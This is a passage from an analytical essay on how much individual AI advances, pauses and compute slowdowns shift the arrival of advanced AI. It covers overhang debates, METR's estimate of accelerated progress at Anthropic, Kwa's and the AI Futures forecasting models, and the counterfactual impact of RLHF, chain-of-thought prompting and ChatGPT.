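Conjecture had replied that closing an overhang is itself an advance. Shah asked why this counted as a rebuttal, since Christiano's point was that such an advance has the benefit of reducing the overhang. The two claims are compatible. Closing an overhang makes AI more capable straight away, which matters a great deal to anyone who thinks each advance carries its own risk, but it may barely change when AI reaches a much higher threshold.

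The commenter who had joined OpenAI set out two conditions under which closing an overhang is clearly harmless. First, it must be extremely likely that somebody would eventually close it anyway. Second, closing it early must not affect capabilities after the date when it would otherwise have closed. This requires that nobody spends more because of impressive demonstrations, that nobody gains new insights from having the better models for longer, and that the overhang isn't the only thing keeping the world from AGI.

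The commenter illustrated this with two extreme cases. In one, the overhang is the last obstacle to AGI, so closing it brings AGI at once. In the other, AGI is X years away, and a button makes X/2 years of capabilities research happen instantly. Research then stops for X/2 years and resumes where it would have been without the button, so AGI arrives on the original date.

The second condition is hard to meet because it rules out both any response from investment and learning from better models, which happens even without extra spending. The commenter first concluded that people who can't be sure the conditions hold should leave the overhang alone. After an exchange with Shah, the commenter retreated to the weaker claim that the benefit of closing an overhang is usually much smaller than the harm from having less time.

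The issue returned in late 2026 with proposals to limit the pace of AI. According to Kaplan, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki suggested that companies adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI. Lorica summarised two problems that Anthropic saw with a limit on pretraining. Companies would have an incentive to get more out of reinforcement learning, and they could use the wait to find better ways to train models. Either would leave them ready to move quickly once the limit rose.

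The same bound applies to a pause. If capability stops improving for a year while chips, money and people keep growing, later thresholds arrive between zero and one year late. Suppose researchers stopped all work on new methods for a year, while inputs kept to a fixed schedule and E^λ doubled every year. A threshold that had been three years away would arrive only about two months late, because the larger field of year three would quickly make up the missing research. A limit that allowed research on methods to continue would leave even less to make up. To delay a distant threshold by the full year, a pause would also have to stop the inputs from growing.

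OpenAI's pretraining may be an example of slower progress followed by faster progress. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham found that its loss began falling about seven times faster in early 2026. gw attributed this to a backlog, citing OpenAI's Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Six months at the new rate lowers loss as much as three and a half years at the old one, which is more than the two years Brockman described. But if gw is right, the failure to scale up had also slowed the old rate. We don't know how far loss would have fallen without that failure, so we can't say how much of the delay OpenAI made up.

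### What slower compute growth would do

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) uses the same research-output equation to forecast how METR's time horizons would change if AI companies could no longer increase their computing power as fast as before. The forecast effects are much larger than those of any plausible one-off gain.

They assumed that a model's time horizon depends on its effective compute, the training compute C multiplied by the efficiency of methods A. For research on methods, they used the equation above with a single input, the computing power that companies spend on experiments. A then settles into growing at λ/β times the growth rate of that input. If training and experiments each take a constant share of the total, the result is

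growth of the time horizon = γ · (1 + λ/β) · growth of total research compute

Here γ is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and methods stay the same. Extra compute raises the horizon both by making training runs bigger and by allowing more of the experiments that improve methods. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too, so a seven-month doubling time becomes fourteen months.

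The formula holds only if γ stays constant as models grow. Whitfill and colleagues checked this with two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members used nearly the same methods but different amounts of compute. They inferred most of the models' horizons from other benchmarks. After adjusting for how efficiently each model used its compute, they estimated γ at about 0.45, so ten times the compute gives a horizon about 2.8 times as long. A single slope explained about 95% of the variation within the families, over roughly four orders of magnitude of compute. The largest models fell somewhat below the line, and the researchers didn't consider the evidence decisive.

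In a forecast based on OpenAI's spending projections to 2030, as reported in September 2025, computing power stays close to its old trend until about 2028 and then grows more slowly.

| Time horizon | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| One week at 50% success | 2 years |
| One month at 50% success | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| One month at 80% success | 7 years |
| One week at 50% success, if γ falls as compute grows | 7 years |

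More demanding milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after growth slows. Suppose the growth rate halves two years from now. A milestone that was three years away arrives one year late, since its last year of progress takes two, and one that was six years away arrives four years late, since its last four years of progress take eight.

A one-off gain in methods does far less under the same assumptions. Whitfill and colleagues noted in passing that after a disturbance, the growth of A returns to its steady rate with a half-life of months. In the model, the lead shrinks with the same half-life, which is the time E^λ takes to double. In OpenAI's data, compute and time horizons grew at nearly the same rate, which suggests that compute doubled about every seven months. At that rate, a 30-day gain made three years before the deadline saves less than a day if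 λ is 1 and about five days if λ is 0.5. When compute growth slows, an early gain keeps its value for longer, but even the full 30 days would be small compared with a delay of several years.

Research depends on researchers as well as chips, but the team treated compute as the only limit, partly to simplify the mathematics. They acknowledged that this choice was contestable. The assumption rules out a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software ever faster without more hardware. In an appendix, they added human researchers, using an estimate that labour carries about two-thirds of the weight in OpenAI's research. Halving compute growth still cut horizon growth by about 45%, because training runs need compute however many researchers a company has, and OpenAI's staff had been growing by only about 60% a year. The appendix didn't cover the possibility that AI itself would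 supply a large and growing amount of research labour.

### Which trends have changed since

The forecast started from a seven-month doubling time, which Kinniment and colleagues now put at about 3.6 months. Under the paper's formula, compute growth would also have had to nearly double, unless something else sped up progress. Reasoning training is an obvious candidate. METR has cautioned that its choice of tasks somewhat affects the trend, but this is unlikely to explain the whole change.

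A one-month horizon is about 167 working hours, fewer than three doublings above the 27 hours that public models had reached by November 2026. On the faster trend of 3.6 months per doubling, models would reach it in about September 2027, before the projected slowdown in compute begins. A slowdown in 2028 could then delay only longer horizons or higher success rates.

OpenAI's spending plans have changed too. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, reported that in February 2026 the company gave investors a compute target of around $600 billion by 2030. A July presentation put compute and infrastructure at about $856 billion for 2026 to 2030. Part of the 43% increase could come from a difference in what the two figures cover. A higher total also doesn't rule out the slowdown, because the forecast depends on how fast compute grows each year. If spending rose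 steeply until 2028 and then flattened, progress would still slow.

Evidence from inside the companies has weakened the assumption that compute alone limits research. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, concluded that extra research labour had already roughly doubled the pace of progress without running into a compute bottleneck. He thought this ruled out the strongest bottleneck views he had seen economists endorse, but not a bottleneck that appears somewhat later, which he had always found more plausible. Some new methods may also work only in larger training runs. If so, a shortage of chips would delay progress even if research labour kept growing.

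## When AI speeds up AI research

An early gain shrinks if the chips, people and money behind AI research grow on a fixed schedule. That assumption is becoming less realistic because AI systems do a growing share of the research. An early gain then also speeds up later research, so more of the gain lasts.

### The feedback loop

In the research-output equation, dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) · E^λ, A is the efficiency of AI methods and E stands for research inputs. Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so E rises in proportion to A. Replacing E with A gives

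dA/dt = c · A^(1+λ−β)

where c is a constant. Each doubling of A makes ideas harder to find, so the next doubling takes 2^β times as much research. It also adds AI researchers, who together get through research 2^λ times as fast. Each doubling therefore takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before.

The ratio λ/β is the returns to research, r, the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. If r is above 1, the extra researchers more than make up for new ideas becoming harder to find, and A follows the hyperbolic curve with a = β(r − 1). If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, each doubling takes longer than the last, and progress fades unless something outside the loop, such as a growing supply of chips, keeps it going.

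The table assumes that β is 1 and that the first doubling takes six months.

| r | Fifth doubling takes | Ten doublings take | Time gained from a 10% advance now | Time gained from a 10% advance after five doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24 months | 37 years | 22 days | 4 months |
| 1 | 6 months | 5 years | 25 days | 25 days |
| 1.5 | 6 weeks | 20 months | 29 days | 5 days |

When r is 1.5, a 10% advance now saves nearly six times as many days as the same advance five doublings later, so people who worry about early pushes are right that they have a larger effect. But the early advance never saves more than the 29 days the field would otherwise have needed to make it.

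Real research depends on both the loop and outside inputs, and r determines how fast a lead fades. In the earlier example, the level doubles every year, β is 1, and a 10% gain is worth 50 days at the start. If all the inputs follow a schedule, 1.6 days of the lead remain after five years. If AI supplies enough of the research to raise r to 0.5, about nine days remain. If r is close to 1, nearly all 50 days remain.

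### Kwa's eight-parameter model

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*, a note that Thomas Kwa wrote in February 2026, puts numbers on a loop of this kind. It forecasts when AI will be able to do 99% of the work of AI research and development, using two equations:

dS/dt = (L/(1 − f))^α · C^ζ · S^(1−β)

f = σ(v · (log(C · S) − log H))

S is the efficiency of AI software, written as A above. L is human labour, C is computing power, and C · S is effective compute. AI can do a share f of research tasks, and H is the effective compute at which that share reaches one half.

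The term L/(1 − f) describes how automating a fraction f of the tasks affects human researchers. If AI does 80% of the tasks, people can spend all their time on the remaining 20% and finish them five times as fast. AI does its own tasks too quickly to delay the work, so the overall speed-up is 1/(1 − f), a rule computer scientists know as Amdahl's law.

The second equation is a logistic curve for automation. It never quite reaches 100%, and v sets its steepness. To get from 50% to 73% automation, effective compute has to grow by a factor of e^(1/v). Kwa chose a logistic curve partly because of an intuition that, in the later stages, each further step in capability should automate a constant fraction of the remaining work.

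Kwa described the values below as educated guesses, taken from other models and from asking around.

| Assumption | Value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency in January 2026 | fivefold a year |
| Share of tasks automated in January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Labour's share of the two exponents, α/(α + ζ) | 0.12 to 0.35 |
| Sum of the exponents, α + ζ | 0.8 to 1 |
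| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Human labour (L) | doubles every year until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
| Computing power (C) | grows 2.6-fold a year until 2029, then more and more slowly |

The median simulation reached 99% automation in late 2032. The date depended mostly on β and 1/v. Labour's share made little difference, because labour and computing power were both growing fast. By 2035, research output in most simulations was 300 to 3,000 times its starting level, and software was between a thousand and ten million times as efficient.

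The feedback loop behind these explosive-looking results is weak. Once AI does most of the work, 1/(1 − f) grows roughly as (C · S)^v, so doubling S makes research only 2^(vα) times as fast. This means r equals vα/β, which is about 0.1 in the middle of Kwa's ranges and below 0.8 even at the most favourable extreme. The model needs outside growth in chips and staff to reach 99% automation.

A one-off gain therefore fades almost completely. With every range set to its midpoint, the model reaches 99% automation around the start of 2033. A 10% software improvement in January 2026, equal to about three weeks of software progress at the time, would bring that date forward by a few hours.

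Kwa's model is deliberately conservative. It excludes full automation, and it allows superexponential growth only if the inputs themselves grow superexponentially. Kwa still concluded that any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalled or people chose to slow it.

The 2032 forecast is now out of date. Software progress in the simulations is fast but subexponential, so its percentage growth rate falls over time. By October 2026, METR judged that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, and that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason. That implies software progress sped up in a year when it slowed slightly in the simulations.

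### The AI Futures Model

Kwa's model is a simplified version of the AI Futures Model, which has 33 parameters. The AI Futures Project built it to replace the forecast behind *AI 2027*. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) divides the path to superintelligence into three stages:

- AI takes over all of a company's coding. The modellers call an AI that can do this an Automated Coder.
- AI acquires "research taste", the skill of choosing research directions, picking experiments and learning from them. An AI that matches the best human researcher at this is a Superhuman AI Researcher, and human researchers are then obsolete.
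- AI improves itself without human help until it nears the limits of intelligence.

The AI Futures Model differs most from Kwa's model in how it treats research taste, which Kwa's model counts as part of coding. In the AI Futures Model, taste can sustain a feedback loop by itself. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of capability takes less time than the last, even with no extra chips and no better coding. The modellers call this a taste-only singularity. Without it, the explosion stalls in some simulations until more computing power arrives.

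The AI Futures Model also allows AI to automate coding completely at a finite level of capability. Unlike Kwa's model, it limits how much progress a fixed number of researchers can make, even with unlimited chips.

The extra detail made the forecasts sensitive to a parameter whose value nobody knows. The original version set the level needed for an Automated Coder by extrapolating METR's time horizons. Kwa found that changing the parameter that controls whether doublings of the horizon get easier could move its arrival from 2028 to 2049.

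By August 2026 the modellers preferred to extrapolate "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). They assumed that uplift minus one grows exponentially, because an uplift of 1 means that AI makes no difference. Daniel Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2 and the uplift from an Automated Coder at 20, so uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings. At his estimate of five months per doubling, that takes 21 months, and the Automated Coder arrives in May 2028.

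Uplift is hard to measure, though. A METR study found 1.04 to 1.2, which METR thought was too low, while a survey of Anthropic staff averaged 4. Kokotajlo's estimate of 2 lay between them. If the true figure had been 4, the same calculation would have put an Automated Coder about 13 months away.

The modellers have twice revised their estimates of how much AI speeds up AI research. The 2025 version put full automation of coding three to five years later than the *AI 2027* model had, mainly because it projected a smaller speedup before that point. In November 2026 they moved their dates sharply earlier because AI seemed to be speeding up research much more than they had expected.

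### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes how METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. They saw scores for unreleased models but didn't test those models themselves.

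The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Different assumptions about the spread of task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said most of these assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic may also have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make its later pace look more impressive.

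When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR said this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors probably mattered a good deal when it began in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that with AI they tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

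Outsiders can't check most of this. METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted more than half of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that the details could help other developers go faster. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measurements and details of bottlenecks. METR based its conclusion that progress had doubled partly on this material, and not everyone on the team agreed with the conclusion.

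There are still reasons to take the finding seriously. According to Brinsa, METR used figures from a private Anthropic report to calculate that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, although the company's public version had said the factor was not yet 2. The result also surprised people who knew the field well. For example, Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026, Mowshowitz reported.

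### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

Cotra argued that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers far more than twice as fast.

Cotra began with effective compute, which grows through larger training runs and better methods. Training runs had not started growing faster, so better methods had to account for the whole doubling in the rate of progress. If methods used to supply half of all progress, their contribution had to triple, from 0.5 to 1.5 times the old total rate. If they used to supply two-thirds, it had to grow 2.5-fold, from two-thirds to one and two-thirds times that rate. She used a range of 2 to 3, partly because the size of the speed-up and AI's share in it were uncertain.

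Researchers looking for better methods need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, the rate of discovery is proportional to the square root of labour times the square root of compute. If compute grows only as it would have anyway, making discovery 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times as much labour.

The last step allows for ideas getting harder to find. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, while Anthropic's human workforce grows at roughly its old rate, so AI has to add more and more labour to keep progress at the new pace. Cotra thought that after several months of this, AI might need to speed up researchers about tenfold, though she called this very uncertain.

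Cotra compared a tenfold speed-up in this sense to a time warp in which each researcher experiences ten days for every day that passes outside. This is different from turning each researcher into a team of ten, and she doubted that Anthropic could have achieved the same speed-up by hiring any number of people.

The tenfold figure depends heavily on how much labour contributes to discovery. If labour has an exponent of 0.5, as Cotra assumed, AI must make researchers about 6 times as fast to make discovery 2.5 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. With an exponent of 0.25, which is near the middle of the range that Kwa used for labour's share, it must make them 39 times as fast.

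AI's share of the acceleration also depends on whether experiment compute stayed on its old path. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argued that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them more computing power. He used a model by Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 · compute^0.45. If only labour rises, it must rise about 5.3-fold to make progress 2.5 times as fast. If compute rises by the same factor as labour, each needs to rise only 2.5-fold. Tadepalli concluded that AI's direct share of the acceleration was below half, rather than METR's 80%.

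The two views conflict less than they seem to, because AI may be what made extra experiments worth paying for. They differ on what would happen if a company couldn't get more chips. On Tadepalli's account, much of the acceleration would stop. He favours regulation that restricts compute for research.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work, which is close to Cotra's figure. METR treated this as very loose evidence because people answered with emoji reactions and may misjudge their own productivity.

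A more concrete measure is how much code researchers write. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. He concluded that if this code was as good and as concise as before, coding agents alone must have made researchers more than twice as productive. For example, if research output is proportional to the square root of the amount of code, eight times the code gives 2.8 times the research. But AI-written code may well be longer or less useful, and Kwa noted that others at METR disagreed with his assumptions and conclusion.

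These estimates support a large speed-up of researchers, but they don't settle whether it is nearer 2 or 10.

### How the new rate moved the forecasts

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) moved their forecasts to 2027 in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, five days after METR published its assessment. They estimated that METR's figures implied a 1.7-fold acceleration due to AI. If AI accounted for 80% of a doubling, its effect would be about the same, since 2^0.8 is 1.74. Three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had given less than a 4% chance of so large an effect by November 2026.

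They tried several ways of dating the arrival of a Superhuman AI Researcher:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in research taste in a straight line | July or September 2027 |
| Extend staff reports of how much AI speeds them up | mid-2028 |
| Extend Anthropic's figures on how much of its research is automated | late 2027 |
| Extend the growth in research speed-up per point of the capability index | July or December 2027 |
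| Keep only runs of the AI Futures Model that match the 1.7-fold acceleration | February 2027 |

All the forecasters concluded that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

A lasting increase in the speed of progress explains much of the move to an earlier date. Kokotajlo had previously given a 50% chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2029, about 26 months away. Progress at 1.7 times the assumed speed would cut the wait to 15 months and bring the date forward to February 2028. At twice the assumed speed, the wait would be 13 months and the date would be December 2027. A one-off gain would have to be worth 11 to 13 months of progress to have the same effect.

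This arithmetic somewhat exaggerates the effect, because the older forecast already allowed for some acceleration. To move the date from early 2028 to the middle of 2027, the forecasters also had to assume either that AI was already closer to the goal than they had thought or that progress would keep speeding up. The straight-line method makes the first assumption and gives a date in 2027 without any further acceleration.

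The February 2027 forecast deserves less weight than the others. It comes from the few simulations that matched the new evidence, to which the model had assigned a very low probability. Those simulations tend to have strong feedback, so they predict further acceleration. When the modellers also required the simulations to show AI speeding up progress by only 1.2 times in May 2026, the predicted date moved later.

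Most of the forecasts also rely on evidence from one company. If METR's lower estimate of 1.4 is right and AI's share is still 80%, the acceleration due to AI is about 1.3-fold. Kokotajlo's old date would then move only to mid-2028.

### Limits on the loop

None of this shows that r is above 1. Progress can double in speed as AI takes over a larger share of research, even if ideas get harder to find too quickly for the loop to sustain itself. Cotra warns that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. Whether it will compound depends on what limits research once labour is plentiful.

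Computing power for experiments is the most obvious limit. Tadepalli used a model in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute has an exponent of 0.45. If β is 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, adding AI researchers raises only the labour term, so r is 0.55 and the feedback loop weakens.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) replies that better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of chips can run more and more experiments. If the compute needed per experiment falls as fast as software improves, the compute term grows along with the labour term. The two exponents add up to 1, so r rises from 0.55 to 1, the point at which the loop can sustain itself. In this example, the disagreement about a runaway loop is over how much better algorithms reduce the compute that useful experiments need.

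The reply works best for ideas that researchers can test on small models. Davidson thinks much progress may come from methods that only show their value at larger scales. Testing those methods takes more chips, no matter how efficient small experiments become.

Forethought also offered evidence that r is above 1. It estimated that AI software efficiency had been doubling about every six months, likely faster than research effort was growing, as measured by the number of researchers. But experiment compute was growing too, and this comparison attributes the extra chips' contribution to the researchers. In Greenblatt's model with β at 1, if labour doubles and compute grows 2.6-fold every year, software grows 1.17 times as fast as labour. That looks like an r above 1, even though r with a fixed supply of chips is 0.55.

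At the other extreme, Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, estimated in September that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times as strong to sustain itself. If that means reaching an r of 1, r is now between 0.1 and 0.2, near the middle of Kwa's ranges. One of Naam's arguments, that there were no signs of acceleration, is much weaker now that METR has published its assessment.

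Training time is another limit. In the earlier table, with r at 1.5, the tenth doubling takes only eight days. A company can't improve its AI researchers that fast if each new model takes months to train. As Forethought points out, more efficient methods can shorten training runs as well. But if a company uses a doubling in efficiency to halve the length of a run, the new model has no more effective compute than the old one. To get twice the effective compute in half the time, it needs methods four times as efficient. When Lifland and colleagues added training runs to the AI Futures Model in August, very fast takeoffs became less likely.

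Extra AI researchers may also duplicate each other's work, and some of that work can't start until earlier results are in. Both problems lower λ, and lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 halves r. AI that thinks faster avoids part of the second problem because it completes sequential steps sooner, but it still has to wait for experiments to finish.

The last limit is judgment. METR's figures mostly cover tasks with clear answers, and Brinsa pointed out that a researcher can get a clean result and still not know what to try next. Anthropic's AI systems could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, although staff saw early signs that this might change. By Amdahl's law, if choosing and interpreting experiments takes 10% of researchers' time and AI can't help with it, AI can make them at most ten times as fast. If AI acquires research taste,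 this limit disappears and the loop gets stronger, as the AI Futures Model assumes.

Lorica (2026) noted in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. The analysis behind that judgment is among the redacted material.

Davidson broke the loop into parts to see which ones the new evidence supported. The link from capability to research labour was much stronger than he had thought, because a modest rise in capability had produced a large rise in labour. The link from labour to total research effort was also stronger, though compute could still become a bottleneck. He was only slightly more optimistic about how much capability a given research effort yields. He concluded that AI would probably automate AI research sooner than he had expected, but that progress might or might not keep accelerating afterwards.

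Even if it doesn't, Davidson expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast, and the faster rate would last. AI would then reach a threshold that was two years away at the old rate in 8 to 12 months.

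## How much one discovery or product has moved AI progress

Automating AI research would permanently change the pace of progress. Most of the advances blamed for bringing dangerous AI closer are smaller, such as a training method, a way of writing prompts or a chatbot. How much one of these moved the arrival date depends on its counterfactual size, which is how long someone else would have taken to make the same advance. That time can be short even when the improvement is large.

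In the earlier example, a method doubles capability overnight in a field that otherwise doubles every year. If a second team would have found the method a month later, the first discovery makes no threshold arrive more than a month sooner. On a plain exponential, thresholds reached after that month arrive when they would have anyway.

Suppose another team finds a 1% improvement that nobody else would have found for ten years. It brings every threshold in those ten years forward by about five days. For a threshold five years away, this improvement matters more than the doubling.

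The one-month limit does not hold if the early discovery attracts money, chips or people that the field would still have lacked when the second team caught up. Arguments about real cases therefore depend on what rivals would have done and how investors reacted.

### RLHF

The reader who called RLHF roughly the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT was comparing ChatGPT with a model that had no such training, while Christiano compared it with what OpenAI would have released if it hadn't used RLHF. He thought training on examples of good dialogue would have had a very similar effect, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because their underlying models were much weaker.

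Comparing two OpenAI models from 2022 gives a rough test of how much RLHF helped. OpenAI trained text-davinci-002 on written demonstrations and on the outputs that human reviewers rated highest. For text-davinci-003, it used RLHF in the full sense, rewarding the model for answers that a second model predicted people would like. Christiano had seen head-to-head comparisons in which the difference was real but modest. Another commenter had run small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, found the results unimpressive, and thought ChatGPT was much better on the day it came out. Neither comparison isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may also have changed the training data between versions.

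Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, provided different evidence in early 2023. Christiano's critic relied on an outside guess that Microsoft had trained it with the next best method after RLHF, and considered the chatbot too badly behaved to be commercially viable. If the guess was right, the alternatives to RLHF were much worse than Christiano thought. However, people seemed impressed by CharacterAI's chatbots, which apparently relied on prompts and on training with role-play dialogue, though the company may have used RLHF as well.

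The critic also doubted that others would have developed RLHF soon. Between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT, no other capabilities-focused lab built its own RLHF system, except possibly Anthropic. Christiano credited ChatGPT to a team led by John Schulman. The critic replied that Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the work if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialisation. If so, Schulman's team is weak evidence that RLHF would have arrived without safety researchers.

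Another commenter argued that if others would have done RLHF anyway, Christiano's work had not helped safety either. Christiano answered that doing things sooner and in a different way matters, and that in most of science and engineering this is "the main kind of effect that anything has". The same reasoning applies to the harm, so a short lead limits both the benefit and the damage.

Reinforcement learning has become far more important since that exchange. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* attributes 18 months of gains in OpenAI's models to further training of a single base model, especially with more reinforcement learning. Much of that training rewards answers that a computer can check, and doesn't depend on human ratings. The gains also don't show that the early work on RLHF had a large counterfactual effect, because every competitor has a reason to look for a method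 this valuable.

### Chain-of-thought prompting

The two sides disagreed about whether a delay had mattered in the case of chain-of-thought prompting. Conjecture said the delay had "drastically" slowed progress. The hobbyists in its account were a small circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game built on OpenAI's language models. Conjecture cited several sources for this, including a Reddit thread.

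Christiano replied in the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* that the delay had almost no effect on timelines. He said people try writing out the steps whenever they want a model to solve mathematics problems, and researchers inside the large laboratories had discussed it many times. In his view, the technique became popular around the time of PaLM, a large Google model from 2022, because models had only then become good enough to benefit from it. He doubted that the developers of the early mathematics models got the idea from AI Dungeon players.

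If Christiano was right about when models became good enough to benefit from the trick, most of the delay in adopting it did not slow progress. Suppose hobbyists found the trick in 2020, models could first make good use of it in January 2022, and the large developers adopted it that April. Publishing it in 2020 would then have sped up progress by three months, not two years.

Christiano also asked what significant gain had come from training models to reason in this way, since ChatGPT and the main coding models of the time didn't rely on it. Conjecture pointed to PaLM and to the technique's usefulness in companies' own research. A much better example came in September 2024, when OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that the step from conventional to reasoning models was equivalent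 to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute. The compute used for notable models has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so a tenfold gain equals about 20 months of growth.

Conjecture was therefore right that the idea could lead to something big. But chain-of-thought prompting had been public for more than two years when o1 appeared, so ignorance of it can't have delayed reasoning models during that time. An earlier start might have brought them forward a little, if researchers had used the extra time to work out how to train them.

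Competitors also caught up quickly. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* notes that the Chinese company DeepSeek seemed to match o1 within months while using less training compute. An improvement worth 20 months may therefore have given its inventor a lead of only a few months. But DeepSeek knew from o1 that the approach worked. Without o1, another company could have taken longer to develop a reasoning model.

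### ChatGPT and investment

ChatGPT added little to what OpenAI's models could already do. OpenAI had released text-davinci-003 a few days earlier, and some commenters attributed the excitement to ChatGPT's free, convenient chat window. The bank UBS estimated that ChatGPT had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. If ChatGPT brought dangerous AI closer, it probably did so by attracting money and people to AI.

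Christiano's critic guessed that ChatGPT had brought in about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. That was 2% to 5% of the critic's estimate of total AI investment in 2023, which was $200 billion to $500 billion including spending inside large technology companies. Christiano was happy to accept the 2–5% figure. He estimated that a rise of that size in total investment would bring AGI forward by one to two weeks, or by less than a week if it lasted only a year. Overall, he thought that not releasing ChatGPT would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

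The critic believed the ChatGPT money would do more harm than this. Most AI investment goes into applications, but much of the ChatGPT money would go directly to AGI, so each dollar might count three to five times as much as an average one. The critic also saw some chance that ChatGPT had made a huge difference to the race between companies, and raised the estimate of its impact by half after seeing the user numbers.

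The research-output equation gives a rough check on these figures. If investment rises by a fraction x and research speed grows with the square root of investment (λ = 0.5), the extra progress is

time gained = how long the rise lasts × (√(1 + x) − 1)

The first two rows below use the range Christiano accepted. The last two apply the critic's multiplier to the original $10 billion, so it counts as $30 billion to $50 billion.

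| Rise in effective investment | Time gained if it lasts one year | Time gained if it lasts five years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 4 days | 18 days |
| 5% | 9 days | 6 weeks |
| 6% | 11 days | 8 weeks |
| 25% | 6 weeks | 7 months |

The first two figures in the one-year column are close to Christiano's guess of less than a week. His estimate for a longer rise is lower than the figures in the five-year column, which don't account for early gains shrinking over time, as he expected. The result depends as much on how long the extra money lasts as on the critic's multiplier.

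How much a product moves AI progress depends on whether it can push investment above what the same capability would otherwise have attracted. ChatGPT clearly did so for a while, because models of nearly the same ability had drawn far less attention a few months earlier. But investors may have been slow to notice what language models could do. If another company's chatbot would have shown them six months later, ChatGPT brought the investment forward by six months, and the arrival of dangerous capabilities by at most that much.

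ChatGPT moved AI progress further ahead only if investment stayed higher than it would have been after a later or quieter launch. A race could keep investment higher, because Google and Microsoft might each spend more in response to the other, and gradual launches might never have alarmed them as much. But the first successful chatbot from any company might have set off the same race.

Investment since then doesn't settle the question. OpenAI alone now has plans for hundreds of billions of dollars of computing power, far more than the critic's $10 billion. But its models are also far more capable than ChatGPT was in 2022, and that might have attracted the same money even if the boom had started less suddenly. I'd be wrong to attribute the whole boom to ChatGPT, but an effect of several months is as easy to defend as Christiano's few weeks.

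### How often someone else finds the same thing

The commenter from AI Impacts compared two accounts of technological progress. One treats it as a trend that depends only on time, and the other as a series of random advances that add up. He thought a third account was closer to the truth, in which researchers draw from a limited stock of possible advances without replacing them. His group hadn't tested it because the technologies in its data weren't slowing down.

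The idea of a limited stock leads to a simple formula. Suppose one team makes an advance early, and each year there is a chance p that someone else would have made it if the first team hadn't. After s years, the chance that the world would still be without it is (1 − p)^s. If the advance is worth g days of progress, then on an exponential curve

expected time gained ≈ g × (1 − p)^s

where s is the number of years to the threshold. The table shows an advance worth 30 days.

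| Yearly chance that someone else makes the advance | Threshold 2 years away | 5 years away | 10 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 29 days | 26 days | 23 days |
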